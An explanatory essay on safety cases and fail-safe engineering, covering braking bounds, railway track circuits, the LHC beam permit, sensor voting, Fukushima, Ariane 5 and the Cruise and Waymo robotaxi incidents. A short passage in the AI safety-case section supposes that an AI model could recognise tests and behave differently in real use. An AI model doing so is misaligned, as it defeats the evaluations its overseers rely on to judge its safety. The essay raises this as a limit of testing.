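A hypothetical shuttle bus runs on a short private road at up to 36 km/h and always has at least 20 metres of visibility ahead.

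- The claim is that the shuttle will stop before hitting a stationary obstacle.
- The argument is that it needs 10 metres to react and 10 metres to brake, so it can stop in time if it detects obstacles at 20 metres, reacts within 1 second and brakes at 5 m/s².
- The evidence is that the sensors detected all 300 obstacles placed at that distance in trials, that computer logs show reaction times below 1 second, and that engineers measured the braking on the road.

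Laying the case out this way shows that the claim is too strong as worded, because by the 3/n bound the miss rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 successful detections. If the shuttle meets an obstacle once in 1,000 trips, the evidence supports the weaker claim that missed detections cause at most one collision in 100,000 trips.

A reviewer then asks about braking in the rain, which nobody measured. On a slippery road the shuttle would brake at only 2 m/s² and need 35 metres to stop, so the safety case fails in wet weather. The operator could run the shuttle only on dry days or slow it in the rain to about 25 km/h, at which it can still stop within 20 metres. The case therefore justifies permitting the shuttle in dry weather but restricting it more tightly in the rain.

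### Safety cases for AI

A safety case for a general-purpose AI model is harder to write because the model has no short list of tasks and there is no human crash rate to compare it with. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that developers could use. A developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For very capable systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

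Inability is the easiest of these to test, but the argument stops working once models become capable enough. The others depend more on how the model behaves when it matters, which a clean test record may not show. The 3/n bound assumes that tests resemble real use, but an AI model, unlike a brake, may be able to tell the two apart and behave differently. In that case, even a million clean test runs would be little evidence of what it would do outside the test.

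Engineers are traditionally required to understand critical components almost completely, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They prefer to place simpler, well-understood guards around the AI so that the safety case depends on the AI as little as possible. The proven program that blocks a driving network's unsafe outputs uses the same idea. This approach is weakest at perception, because a guard that must recognise a pedestrian may itself need machine learning, which brings back part of the original problem.

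More recent work uses AI to produce evidence for safety cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and looks for rare situations in which an autonomous machine fails. One language model reads the machine's requirements and a description of its environment, then writes a test scenario. A second model criticises the scenario, the first revises it, and a simulator runs it. If the scenario exposes a weakness, the system tries similar ones; otherwise, it looks for something new. It then groups the results to identify what triggered the failures. Hodge and colleagues report that the system found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods.

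A search like this can show that a machine is unsafe in some situation, and engineers can then fix the fault or exclude the situation. But its tests can't be counted toward the n in 3/n, because that bound requires situations to appear in roughly the proportions of normal use, and the search is designed to find unusual ones. A thousand difficult scenarios without a failure are encouraging, but they don't give a failure rate for normal use.

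### Favourable evidence and the search for defeaters

The developer who wants permission usually also writes the safety case, so critics can object that it may include only favourable evidence. Such a selection can mislead even if every statement and calculation in the safety case is correct. Suppose a system is just bad enough that it has a 5% chance of getting through a test campaign without a failure. If the developer ran only one campaign, a clean result would be reasonable evidence that the system was better than that. But a developer who ran 14 campaigns on such a system would have a 51% chance of at least one clean result, and could report only that one.

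Developers can counter selective reporting by registering tests before they run them and reporting every result, including those of abandoned campaigns. This doesn't address tests that nobody thought to run, so Bloomfield, Rushby and others ask reviewers to look for defeaters, which are reasons an argument could fail even if its evidence is accurate. The wet road is a defeater for the shuttle. Another would be that all 300 test obstacles were pale boxes, while a real obstacle might be a black tyre on dark tarmac.

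Whoever makes the case must answer each defeater with new evidence, a narrower claim or an admission that some doubt remains. This is a better practice than adding support for what everyone already believes. For example, detecting a 301st pale box would barely change the limit on the miss rate, but a single missed tyre would overturn the argument.

Still, searching for defeaters does not fully answer the objection. Reviewers can raise only the doubts that occur to them, and they may lack the time, access or independence to pursue those doubts. A list of answered defeaters can also make a case look more complete than it is. The method works best when reviewers can run their own tests and gain nothing from approval.

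### Building confidence from limited operation

Even an honest and well-reviewed case faces a circular problem, because the most convincing evidence comes from operation, and the system is not allowed to operate until it has that evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that measuring the safety of driverless cars accurately might be impossible until very many of them were on the road. Refusing all operation until then would make the restriction permanent, and RAND later used a model to estimate the deaths that such waiting could cause.

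The usual solution is to start small. Developers first test cars with a trained driver who can take over, then run a few without one, and add more if nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for this reason, together with regulations that change as the evidence comes in. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini found the gradual approach sound under certain conditions. Their paper addresses the possible objection that a short clean record proves almost nothing, as the t/(t + s) formula shows.

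A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the design, reviews and earlier tests justify a probability p that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n clean miles, the chance of a failure in the next m miles is

(1 − p)(e^(−λn) − e^(−λ(n + m))) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λn))

The numerator is the probability that the system has a fault, survives the first n miles and then fails in the next m. The denominator is the probability that it survives the first n miles, with or without a fault. Since nobody knows the failure rate λ, a cautious assessor uses the value that makes the risk highest. That value is intermediate, because a very high rate would probably have caused a failure already and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon.

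The table gives the results after 1 million clean miles, perhaps driven with a safety driver on board.

| Next stage | Risk of failure with no prior opinion | Highest risk if p = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 miles | 9% | 0.4% |
| 1 million miles | 50% | 2.6% |
| 10 million miles | 91% | 7.3% |

Prior confidence and the size of the next step both make a large difference. After 10 million clean miles, the next million carries a risk of at most 0.4%. An assessor who would not accept a 7.3% risk might accept that, and each clean stage then justifies a longer one.

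The 90% figure needs its own justification, such as a simple design or a good record with similar systems. Under the track-record formula, reaching 90% would take eight comparable successes and no failures, which few developers of new technology can offer. The calculation also requires the later stages to resemble the earlier ones. A million miles in dry suburbs are weak evidence of how a self-driving car will handle its first night of snow, and a safety driver who steps in early may hide the failures the test was meant to reveal.

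No vehicle in traffic can have zero chance of a serious crash, so a realistic safety case assumes a rate of dangerous faults too low to matter at the planned scale, rather than no dangerous faults at all. If a serious failure occurs soon after an expansion, it counts heavily against the assumption that supported expanding. The operator then has to return to a smaller stage until it has found the cause and rebuilt the case.

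## Permission that ends unless it is renewed

Permission to operate can remain in force after the evidence for it is out of date. A safe system can become unsafe within a minute if a rail breaks, a sensor fails or a driver faints. Relying on someone to send a stop order is risky, because the fault that creates the hazard may also block the order. Engineers therefore often let the system operate only while it keeps receiving a signal that permits it to. A cut wire, a dead sensor or a failed radio then restricts the system just as a deliberate order would.

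### Rails, pedals and magnets

Railways have used this idea since the nineteenth century in the track circuit, which detects whether a train is on a stretch of line. Insulated joints separate the stretch electrically from its neighbours. A battery at one end sends a current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the coil holds a contact closed, and the signal guarding the stretch can show green. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and most of the current takes that shorter path. The coil can then no longer hold the contact closed, so the contact opens and the signal turns red.

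A flat battery, a broken wire or a clean break in a rail also cuts the current to the coil, so the signal turns red. The designers could instead have made the train complete a circuit that lights a red lamp. That would work equally well on most days, but a broken wire would leave the signal green with a train on the line.

Track circuits can still give false permissions. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails may insulate the wheels, so current keeps reaching the relay even when a train is there. Stray current can have the same effect.

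The dead man's switch applies the same idea to a person. A train driver has to hold down a spring-loaded handle or pedal, and letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack and died at the controls, and the weight of the slumped body kept the pedal down. Because an incapacitated driver's weight can keep the pedal down, many trains also have a vigilance device, which sounds a buzzer every minute or so and applies the brakes unless the driver releases and presses the pedal again or moves another control.

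The vigilance device is harder to fool because it requires a signal that changes. A slumped body, a welded contact or a short circuit can produce a steady signal, but few faults can mimic a pedal being pressed and released at the right times. Many spacecraft have a similar timer that resets with each valid command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries other settings, such as a backup receiver, until a command gets through.

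In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system cuts the current, and the rods fall in and absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction. A power cut has the same effect. Criterion 23 of the US design criteria for nuclear plants, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a protection system to "fail into a safe state or into a state demonstrated to be acceptable" if it is disconnected, loses its energy supply or meets conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. The second option allows equipment that is not safe when it switches off.

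Loss of energy is easier to guard against than an internal failure in an instrument. A guide to fail-safe design from Los Alamos National Laboratory covers lost electricity, air supply and control signals, but not these internal failures. An instrument that still has power but gives a wrong reading needs other safeguards.

### The beam permit of the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a ring of 26.7 kilometres. A beam that strays can damage the machine, so the fallback state is an empty ring. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, sets out formally how such a machine should respond when part of its own protection fails. Let B be a protective barrier, such as a monitor that detects escaping protons, and let χ be the permit for the operation that needs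 B, with the value 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "not permitted". If B develops a credible fault, then

either B still does its job, or χ becomes 0 and/or the machine moves to a protected state.

The outcome to avoid is

B is unavailable and χ = 1.

Sakharov writes that a failure in the protection "should not silently preserve permission". A backup may take over and keep the machine running, but if nothing can do the failed protection's job, operation has to end, even though nothing is wrong with the beam.

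At the LHC the permit is a physical signal. *Fibre Monitoring System for the Beam Permit Loops at the LHC*, a 2015 paper on the optical fibres that carry it, describes two signals that switch on and off 9.375 and 8.375 million times a second and travel around the ring in opposite directions. They pass through 17 controllers. Each controller collects permits from nearby equipment and passes the signal on only if every required permit is present. A fault leads to an empty ring as follows:

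1. A magnet's power supply falters, say, and the beam drifts. Protons hit the surrounding equipment and produce showers of other particles.
2. One of roughly 4,000 beam-loss monitors picks up a shower. Its electronics add up the signal over 12 time windows, from 40 microseconds to 84 seconds, and compare each total with a threshold. The short windows catch sudden bursts and the long ones catch slow leaks.
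3. A total exceeds its threshold, and the monitoring system withdraws its permit. Certain faults in the monitoring system itself have the same result.
4. The local controller stops passing on the signal.
5. The beam dumping system detects that the signal has gone. Since the loops run in opposite directions, the interruption can reach it by the shorter way round, which is at most half the ring. Light in a fibre covers that in about 67 microseconds.
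6. The dumping system waits for the abort gap, a stretch of the beam lasting 3 microseconds that contains almost no protons. Its 15 kicker magnets take about that long to reach full strength, and any protons passing in the meantime would be deflected only part of the way and could hit the machine.
7. The kickers push the beam out of the ring within one turn. Another 15 magnets steer it towards a large absorber, and 10 more sweep it across the surface so that the energy does not all land in one spot.

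*Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) reports that the Large Hadron Collider's ring is empty within about three turns of the beam, or 270 microseconds, after the interlock signal starts. The same signal blocks new beam from entering and prompts other systems to supply the data they recorded just before the dump, according to *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016). Engineers use those data to find the cause of the dump, which they need to know before they can safely restart.

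Engineers setting up the machine sometimes have to ignore, or "mask", certain permits, which they may do only with a beam too weak to cause serious damage. As Sakharov explains, the permitted number of protons falls roughly as the energy to the power of −1.7. The limit at the design energy of 7 TeV is therefore about a hundredth of the limit at the injection energy of 0.45 TeV. If the beam exceeds the limit, the masked permits automatically count again, so nobody has to remember to remove the masks. But this depends on correct readings of beam energy and intensity, which several protection systems share. One wrong reading could leave several masks in place with a dangerous beam.

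### Reaching the fallback state in time

Ending a system's permission helps only if the system can still reach its fallback state. The time it needs to reach that state must therefore always be shorter than the time left before its permission ends.

Trains show this most clearly. On lines with modern cab signalling, a train receives a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. If D is the distance to that point, the train must always satisfy the same inequality as the vehicle approaching a bend:

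vt + v²/(2a) ≤ D

A train moving at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) that needs 5 seconds to react and brakes at 0.5 m/s² travels 200 metres before the brakes act and 1,600 while braking. If its authority extends 5 kilometres ahead, it can continue at full speed for 3,200 metres, or 80 seconds, while it waits for an extension. If none arrives, it brakes and stops where its authority ends. A train that started braking only when its authority ended would run 1,800 metres past that point, perhaps into a stretch reserved for another train.

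Under Sakharov's matching condition for faults, the time to detect a fault, process it, send the signal, operate the equipment and bring the machine to a protected state must add up to less than the time before damage becomes unavoidable. Some faults at the LHC, especially while beam is entering or leaving the ring, develop too fast for any such response. For those, the machine relies on absorbers and collimators, which are solid blocks of material already in position.

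The fallback equipment must also stay in working order. According to *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016), the LHC dumps the beam while it still can if the conditions for a clean dump start to degrade, for example because cooling or electrical power is failing. *SuperB* (2007), a design report for another collider, lists triggers for removing the beam, including a drop below 80% in the voltage of the magnet that removes it.

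Rockets are a harder case because their fallback is itself dangerous. Under section 450.108 of the US launch rules in the eCFR, the flight safety system must abort the flight if tracking data is invalid and the rocket could go on to violate a safety limit. Aborting can mean destroying the rocket. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that data may be lost because of a harmless gap in communication. Destroying a healthy rocket then adds risk, even over the open ocean, where there are ships and aircraft. The rules also require safety limits designed to avoid aborts that would increase the overall risk to the public.

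The FAA's solution is a timer that starts when all tracking data disappears. If it reaches zero, the system aborts the flight. To set the timer's length, engineers simulate many failures that begin during normal flight and discard those in which the rocket breaks up before it reaches a boundary, such as a safety limit. For the rest, they measure the time from the failure to the boundary. The timer can't be set for longer than the shortest of these times.

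Suppose that simulated failures 60 seconds after launch take 7.8, 9.4 and 12.1 seconds to reach a boundary. The timer for that moment is based on the shortest time, usually rounded down to whole seconds, so it is 7 seconds. The FAA also wants the timer to outlast ordinary gaps in the data with 99% confidence. If the timer must be at least 5 seconds to do that, a 7-second timer satisfies both conditions. If it must be at least 9 seconds, no timer does, and the operator has to refine the analysis, move the safety limits or change the mission.

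The time allowed also depends on the rocket's last confirmed state. If it had already left its normal path but could still complete a useful mission, the simplest approach allows only the time the signal normally takes to return, typically a second or less. If it could no longer complete a useful mission, the abort should be immediate, unless debris could fall on a populated area. Once the rocket can no longer reach any safety limit, lost data should not trigger an abort.

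### How many sensors must agree

When a system stops by default, any faulty sensor can cause a spurious trip. Adding sensors can reduce these trips or the number of missed hazards, depending on how many sensors it takes to stop the system.

Let p be the probability that a sensor fails to respond when a hazard arises, which engineers call failure on demand. Let s be the number of false alarms per sensor per year, and r the time in years before someone corrects a false alarm. Assume for now that the sensors fail independently.

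If either of two sensors can stop the system, it misses a hazard only when both fail, which has probability p². But a false alarm from either sensor causes a trip, so there are 2s spurious trips a year. If both sensors must agree, the system misses a hazard when either one fails, which has probability about 2p. A spurious trip then requires two overlapping false alarms. First alarms occur at a rate of 2s, and the other sensor has a probability of about sr of also giving a false alarm before the first is corrected, so there are about 2s²r spurious trips a year.

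If any two of three sensors can stop the system, three pairs could fail together, so the probability of a miss is about 3p², where p is the probability that one sensor fails. If each sensor gives false alarms at a rate s, and each false alarm takes time r to correct, first false alarms occur at a rate of 3s. Either of the other two sensors may also give a false alarm before the first is corrected, so false stops occur at a rate of 3s × 2sr = 6s²r. The table uses p = 1%, one false alarm per sensor every two years, and one day to correct it.

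| Sensors needed to stop the system | Probability of missing a hazard | Example | Spurious trips per year | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only one | p | 1 in 100 | s | 1 every 2 years |
| Either of two | p² | 1 in 10,000 | 2s | 1 a year |
| Both of two | 2p | 1 in 50 | 2s²r | 1 in 730 years |
| Two of three | 3p² | 1 in 3,300 | 6s²r | 1 in 240 years |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce either missed hazards or spurious trips, but the other error doubles compared with a single sensor. "Two of three" reduces both errors but requires two more sensors than a single-sensor system. It misses three times as many hazards as "either of two", but makes over 200 times fewer spurious trips.

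Criterion 21 of the US nuclear criteria requires that no single failure disables the protection, which rules out the single-sensor and "both of two" arrangements. It also requires that engineers can test the protection while the reactor is running. With "two of three", they can set the sensor under test to count as an alarm, and either of the other two can then stop the reactor.

Testing matters because a dead sensor can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If 2% of sensors die unnoticed each year and engineers test them annually, a sensor is dead on average 1% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to less than 0.1%. (If engineers test both sensors of a pair on the same day, the average chance that both are dead is a third higher than p², because both are most likely to be dead just before the next test.)

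Independence is the weak point of these formulas. Two sensors may share a power supply, a software bug or a technician who calibrates both wrongly. If c is the probability that a shared cause disables both, and q is each sensor's remaining probability of failure, Sakharov gives the chance of losing both as

c + (1 − c)q²

Suppose that a tenth of the 1% comes from causes that disable every sensor at once. Then c is 0.1% and q is 0.9%. "Either of two" now misses about 1 hazard in 925 instead of 1 in 10,000, and "two of three" misses about 1 in 800. Most of these misses come from c, so adding identical sensors can't bring the miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If a tenth of false alarms are shared too, "two of three" has a spurious trip about every 19 years instead of every 240.

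Reducing c usually requires different kinds of sensors, which Criterion 22 calls for where practical. At the LHC, a magnet fault may show up first in electrical measurements, then in the beam's position and finally as escaping protons. But Sakharov notes that different monitors may still depend on the same dumping system, so using different sensors doesn't make the whole chain independent.

### When missing information counts as permission

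A system can require a positive signal to run and still have the wrong default for some of the information it depends on. After a restart in 2017, the signalling on Britain's Cambrian line omitted temporary speed restrictions, which lower the usual limit where, for example, the track is in poor condition.

A temporary restriction is an exception to a general permission. If the restrictions disappear, the line looks the same as one that has none, and the usual, higher limit applies. Saltzer and Schroeder identified this weakness in basing access on exclusion, where a fault allows what should have been stopped, without any sign that something is wrong.

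One remedy is for the signalling system to distinguish an empty list of restrictions from a missing one. After a restart, it could withhold movement authorities, or impose a low speed everywhere, until it received a complete, dated list. A line with no restrictions would need a message stating that there were none. A separate check could then compare the restrictions sent to trains with the original list rather than with the signalling computer's own record, which might contain the same error.

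### Silent failures

All these devices respond when something is missing, such as a current, a pulse or a message. They offer much less protection against a signal that arrives on time but is wrong. Carrone's list of what can go wrong in accelerator control systems includes wrong sensor data that the system treats as correct.

Learned systems make this problem worse, because a neural network can produce a confident answer about a situation unlike anything in its training. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, calls the result a silent failure, in which the system carries on, apparently confident, with a false picture of the world. The review formally defines a silent failure as any case in which the system authorises an action that is unacceptable in the true situation or not supported by sufficient evidence. By this definition,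 a robot that drives through an unseen gap has failed even if it happens to hit nothing.

In Or's example, a warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so with a safety margin of 0.2 metres it needs 0.95 metres to stop. A hidden pallet leaves it only 0.8 metres, but an out-of-date map shows the path as clear. The instruction, "move to the target pallet", is harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests passes it. The motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. No component checks whether the map is good enough to act on.

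A cautious system could allow a movement only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with the evidence. Suppose the robot estimates 2 metres of clear space, give or take 0.3. The worst case is 1.7 metres, so it drives on. Had it used the correct margin of 1.3 metres, the worst case would have been 0.7 metres and it would have stopped. The method works only if the system estimates its own uncertainty realistically, which it may not do during a silent failure.

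Expiring permission does help with old data. Suppose the map showed 5 metres of clear space at its last update, and a person might be walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The gap could be closing at 2.7 metres per second. The robot takes a second to stop, during which it travels 0.95 metres and the person could cover another 1.5 metres. That leaves 2.55 metres, which could close in about 0.9 seconds, so the robot should begin to stop if it gets no fresh map within that time.

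Permission that expires does not protect against fresh data that the system misreads, because each new error renews the permission. Running three copies of the same network and taking a vote would add little, because c in the formula for shared faults would be almost as large as p. A laser scanner that cuts power to the wheels when anything comes too close is more useful, if it does not depend on the network or the map.

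Engineers can also test the network during operation by placing markers at known points along the route and withdrawing permission if it misses one. Regulation No. 157 similarly requires a car to have detected a distant object since it started. Such tests reveal a blocked camera or a network that has stopped working. They are much weaker evidence that the network will detect unfamiliar objects, because a robot that finds every marker may still mistake a sheet of clear plastic for open space.

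## Choosing a state that is safe to fall back to

When the LHC loses its beam permit, it falls back to an empty ring, which can stay empty for months without harming anyone. Few systems have such a good fallback state. A suitable one has to pass three tests:

- it is safer than continuing;
- the system can reach it from its current situation, using the parts that still work;
- it stays safe for as long as the restriction lasts.

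### Trains, reactors, aircraft and doors

A stopped train usually passes all three tests. Its brakes work without power, and the signals keep other trains away. But if the train is on fire in a long tunnel, stopping may fail the first test because smoke would gather around the passengers. Driving on to the exit may be safer. On a hot day, a stranded train without ventilation may fail the third test within hours. Passengers then force the doors and walk along the track, where there may be live rails.

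A nuclear reactor passes the third test only if something keeps cooling it. The control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission continue to give off heat. A standard approximation for this heat, as a share of full power, is

0.0622 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. After a year of running, the formula gives 6% one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. One per cent of that is enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

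When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the Unit 1 reactor at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed. The plant lost outside power, and the main steam valves closed automatically. According to a timeline from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, this "Fail Close" response ended normal cooling. Unit 1 still had an isolation condenser, which condenses the reactor's steam in a cooled pipe and returns the water by gravity, without pumps. Then the tsunami arrived, and the unit lost AC power 51 minutes after the earthquake and battery power after 60, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

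Two of the condenser's valves shut automatically when power is lost, according to Modern Power Systems. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves closed almost completely and the condenser stopped working from then on. The fuel later melted. Closing the valves is the safe choice if a broken pipe is leaking radioactive steam, but not if the fuel is overheating. The valves closed because of the power loss, without any evidence of which hazard was present.

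An aircraft's fallback state is to be on the ground, and it has to keep flying until it gets there, so the second test is the hardest. Regulators deal with part of this before take-off by allowing twin-engine airliners to fly only on routes that stay within a set flying time, on one engine, of an airport where they could land. On many modern airliners, flight computers that lose some of their sensors switch to simpler control modes and leave more to the pilots.

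An electrically locked door faces two hazards that require opposite states. When the power fails, the lock should open if the building is on fire, so that people can escape, but stay shut if a burglar has cut the cable. The usual solution is a mechanical handle on the inside that always works, as on a shop's emergency exit. This works only if the dangerous people are outside. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that the crew inside could keep locked. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

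### The guidance units of Ariane 5

Some systems have no safe way to shut down. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Two guidance units, one active and one in reserve, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what went wrong:

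1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off, when it no longer had any purpose. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. One of the routine's values became too large for the 16-bit format that was supposed to hold it, which has a maximum of 32,767, and this caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The reserve unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later.
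4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic message, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, the only kind the designers had planned for, because the other unit can take over. But a software fault affects both units, and neither could restart because the rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate in flight. The Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal" and that it had switched off two healthy units. Continuing would have been safer, because the rocket did not need the value that caused the error.

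The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort" data. It also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until they can demonstrate that it is correct. These recommendations are compatible because restricting a doubtful guidance unit means making the rest of the rocket rely on it less, which may not require switching it off. Best-effort data can be wrong, so the unit has to mark it as doubtful and the main computer has to recognise the mark.

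### When refusing access is dangerous

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of granting access only by permission assumes that refusal is safe. The computer scientist Fabio Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, sets out the reasoning behind the rule:

1. The purpose of a system is to use information. (Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed this without stating it.)
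2. Having no access is a safe state.
3. If access requires permission and a request for it fails, the user is back in the state of having no access.
4. The failure is therefore safe.

The second premise depends on the first. If Alice is reading one file and the system wrongly refuses to show her another, she has the same information as before and no secret has leaked. Massacci changes the first premise because many systems now control physical objects. If a request fails, the user can't control the object, and it keeps doing whatever it was doing. The conclusion follows only if it is also safe for the object to continue.

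In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack on a heating system cut its internet connection. The heaters kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore the connection, until the heating went off. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall. Massacci notes that the outcome might have been worse if the software had refused manual access.

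The other main example is the Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019. A faulty sensor gave the software false readings, and the software pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Massacci compares this to a computer denying a user's request for administrator rights. The comparison is loose, because no access rule blocked the pilots, and a stricter default for the software might have saved them. A designer who applies "deny by default" therefore also has to decide who or what is denied. Boeing's later redesign disables the software's nose-down function when the aircraft's two sensors disagree.

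Refusal can also be dangerous in systems that only hold information. A doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's record may give a drug the patient is allergic to. Massacci's first premise is therefore not quite enough to make refusal safe, which strengthens the argument against making refusal the default for every system. Massacci also notes that a US government catalogue of security measures tells organisations to choose whether a system should fail open or closed, but doesn't explain how to choose.

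### The Cruise crash

For driverless cars, the fallback state is called a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. How a vehicle stops depends on the circumstances. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road, which pulls over to the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, which stops immediately.

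On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made a pedestrian's injuries worse by trying to reach its fallback state. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from reports that Cruise commissioned. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped within 1.8 seconds, with her underneath.

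The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over. It dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. It stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the car detected as a problem with its own movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

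The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here it failed the first test, and the car lacked the information to recognize this. Moving to a fallback state can itself cause harm, so the move also needs evidence that it is safe. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote help is justified. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of intense criticism of earlier robotaxis that had blocked traffic.

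### The San Francisco blackout

Waiting for remote help also caused trouble two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, which Fortune reported was nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

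Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose sharply, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

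Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation checks created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 30 the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 200 cars after 20 minutes. A car that joins the queue then has to wait 10 minutes. If stopped cars block others, which also ask for help, the queue grows faster. These numbers are invented; at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA.

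Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as ordinary waits in traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the blackout began. Seven incidents involved public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They were on hold for most of the time they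 spent on these calls, including most of one 53-minute call.

The city cautions that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Still, three obstructed emergency responses are serious. In January 2026, a Waymo representative told the regulator that such obstructions had happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, the company apologised and one of its officials admitted, "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

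Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure", saying that Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Bryant Walker Smith's Stanford analysis, *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests several possible causes of the jams, including lost communications, remote advice that the cars would not accept, and a poor system for deciding which requests to answer first. Waymo's explanation best fits the last of these, although a staff shortage would also fit. In some places robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

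Smith also criticises the definition of a minimal risk condition. An earlier post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) distinguishes the state a driving system can attain from the state people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best any driver could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the system has still failed, because a working one would have reached the shoulder. Without this distinction, the definition is circular, because a car that can only stop in its lane always achieves its own "minimal risk".

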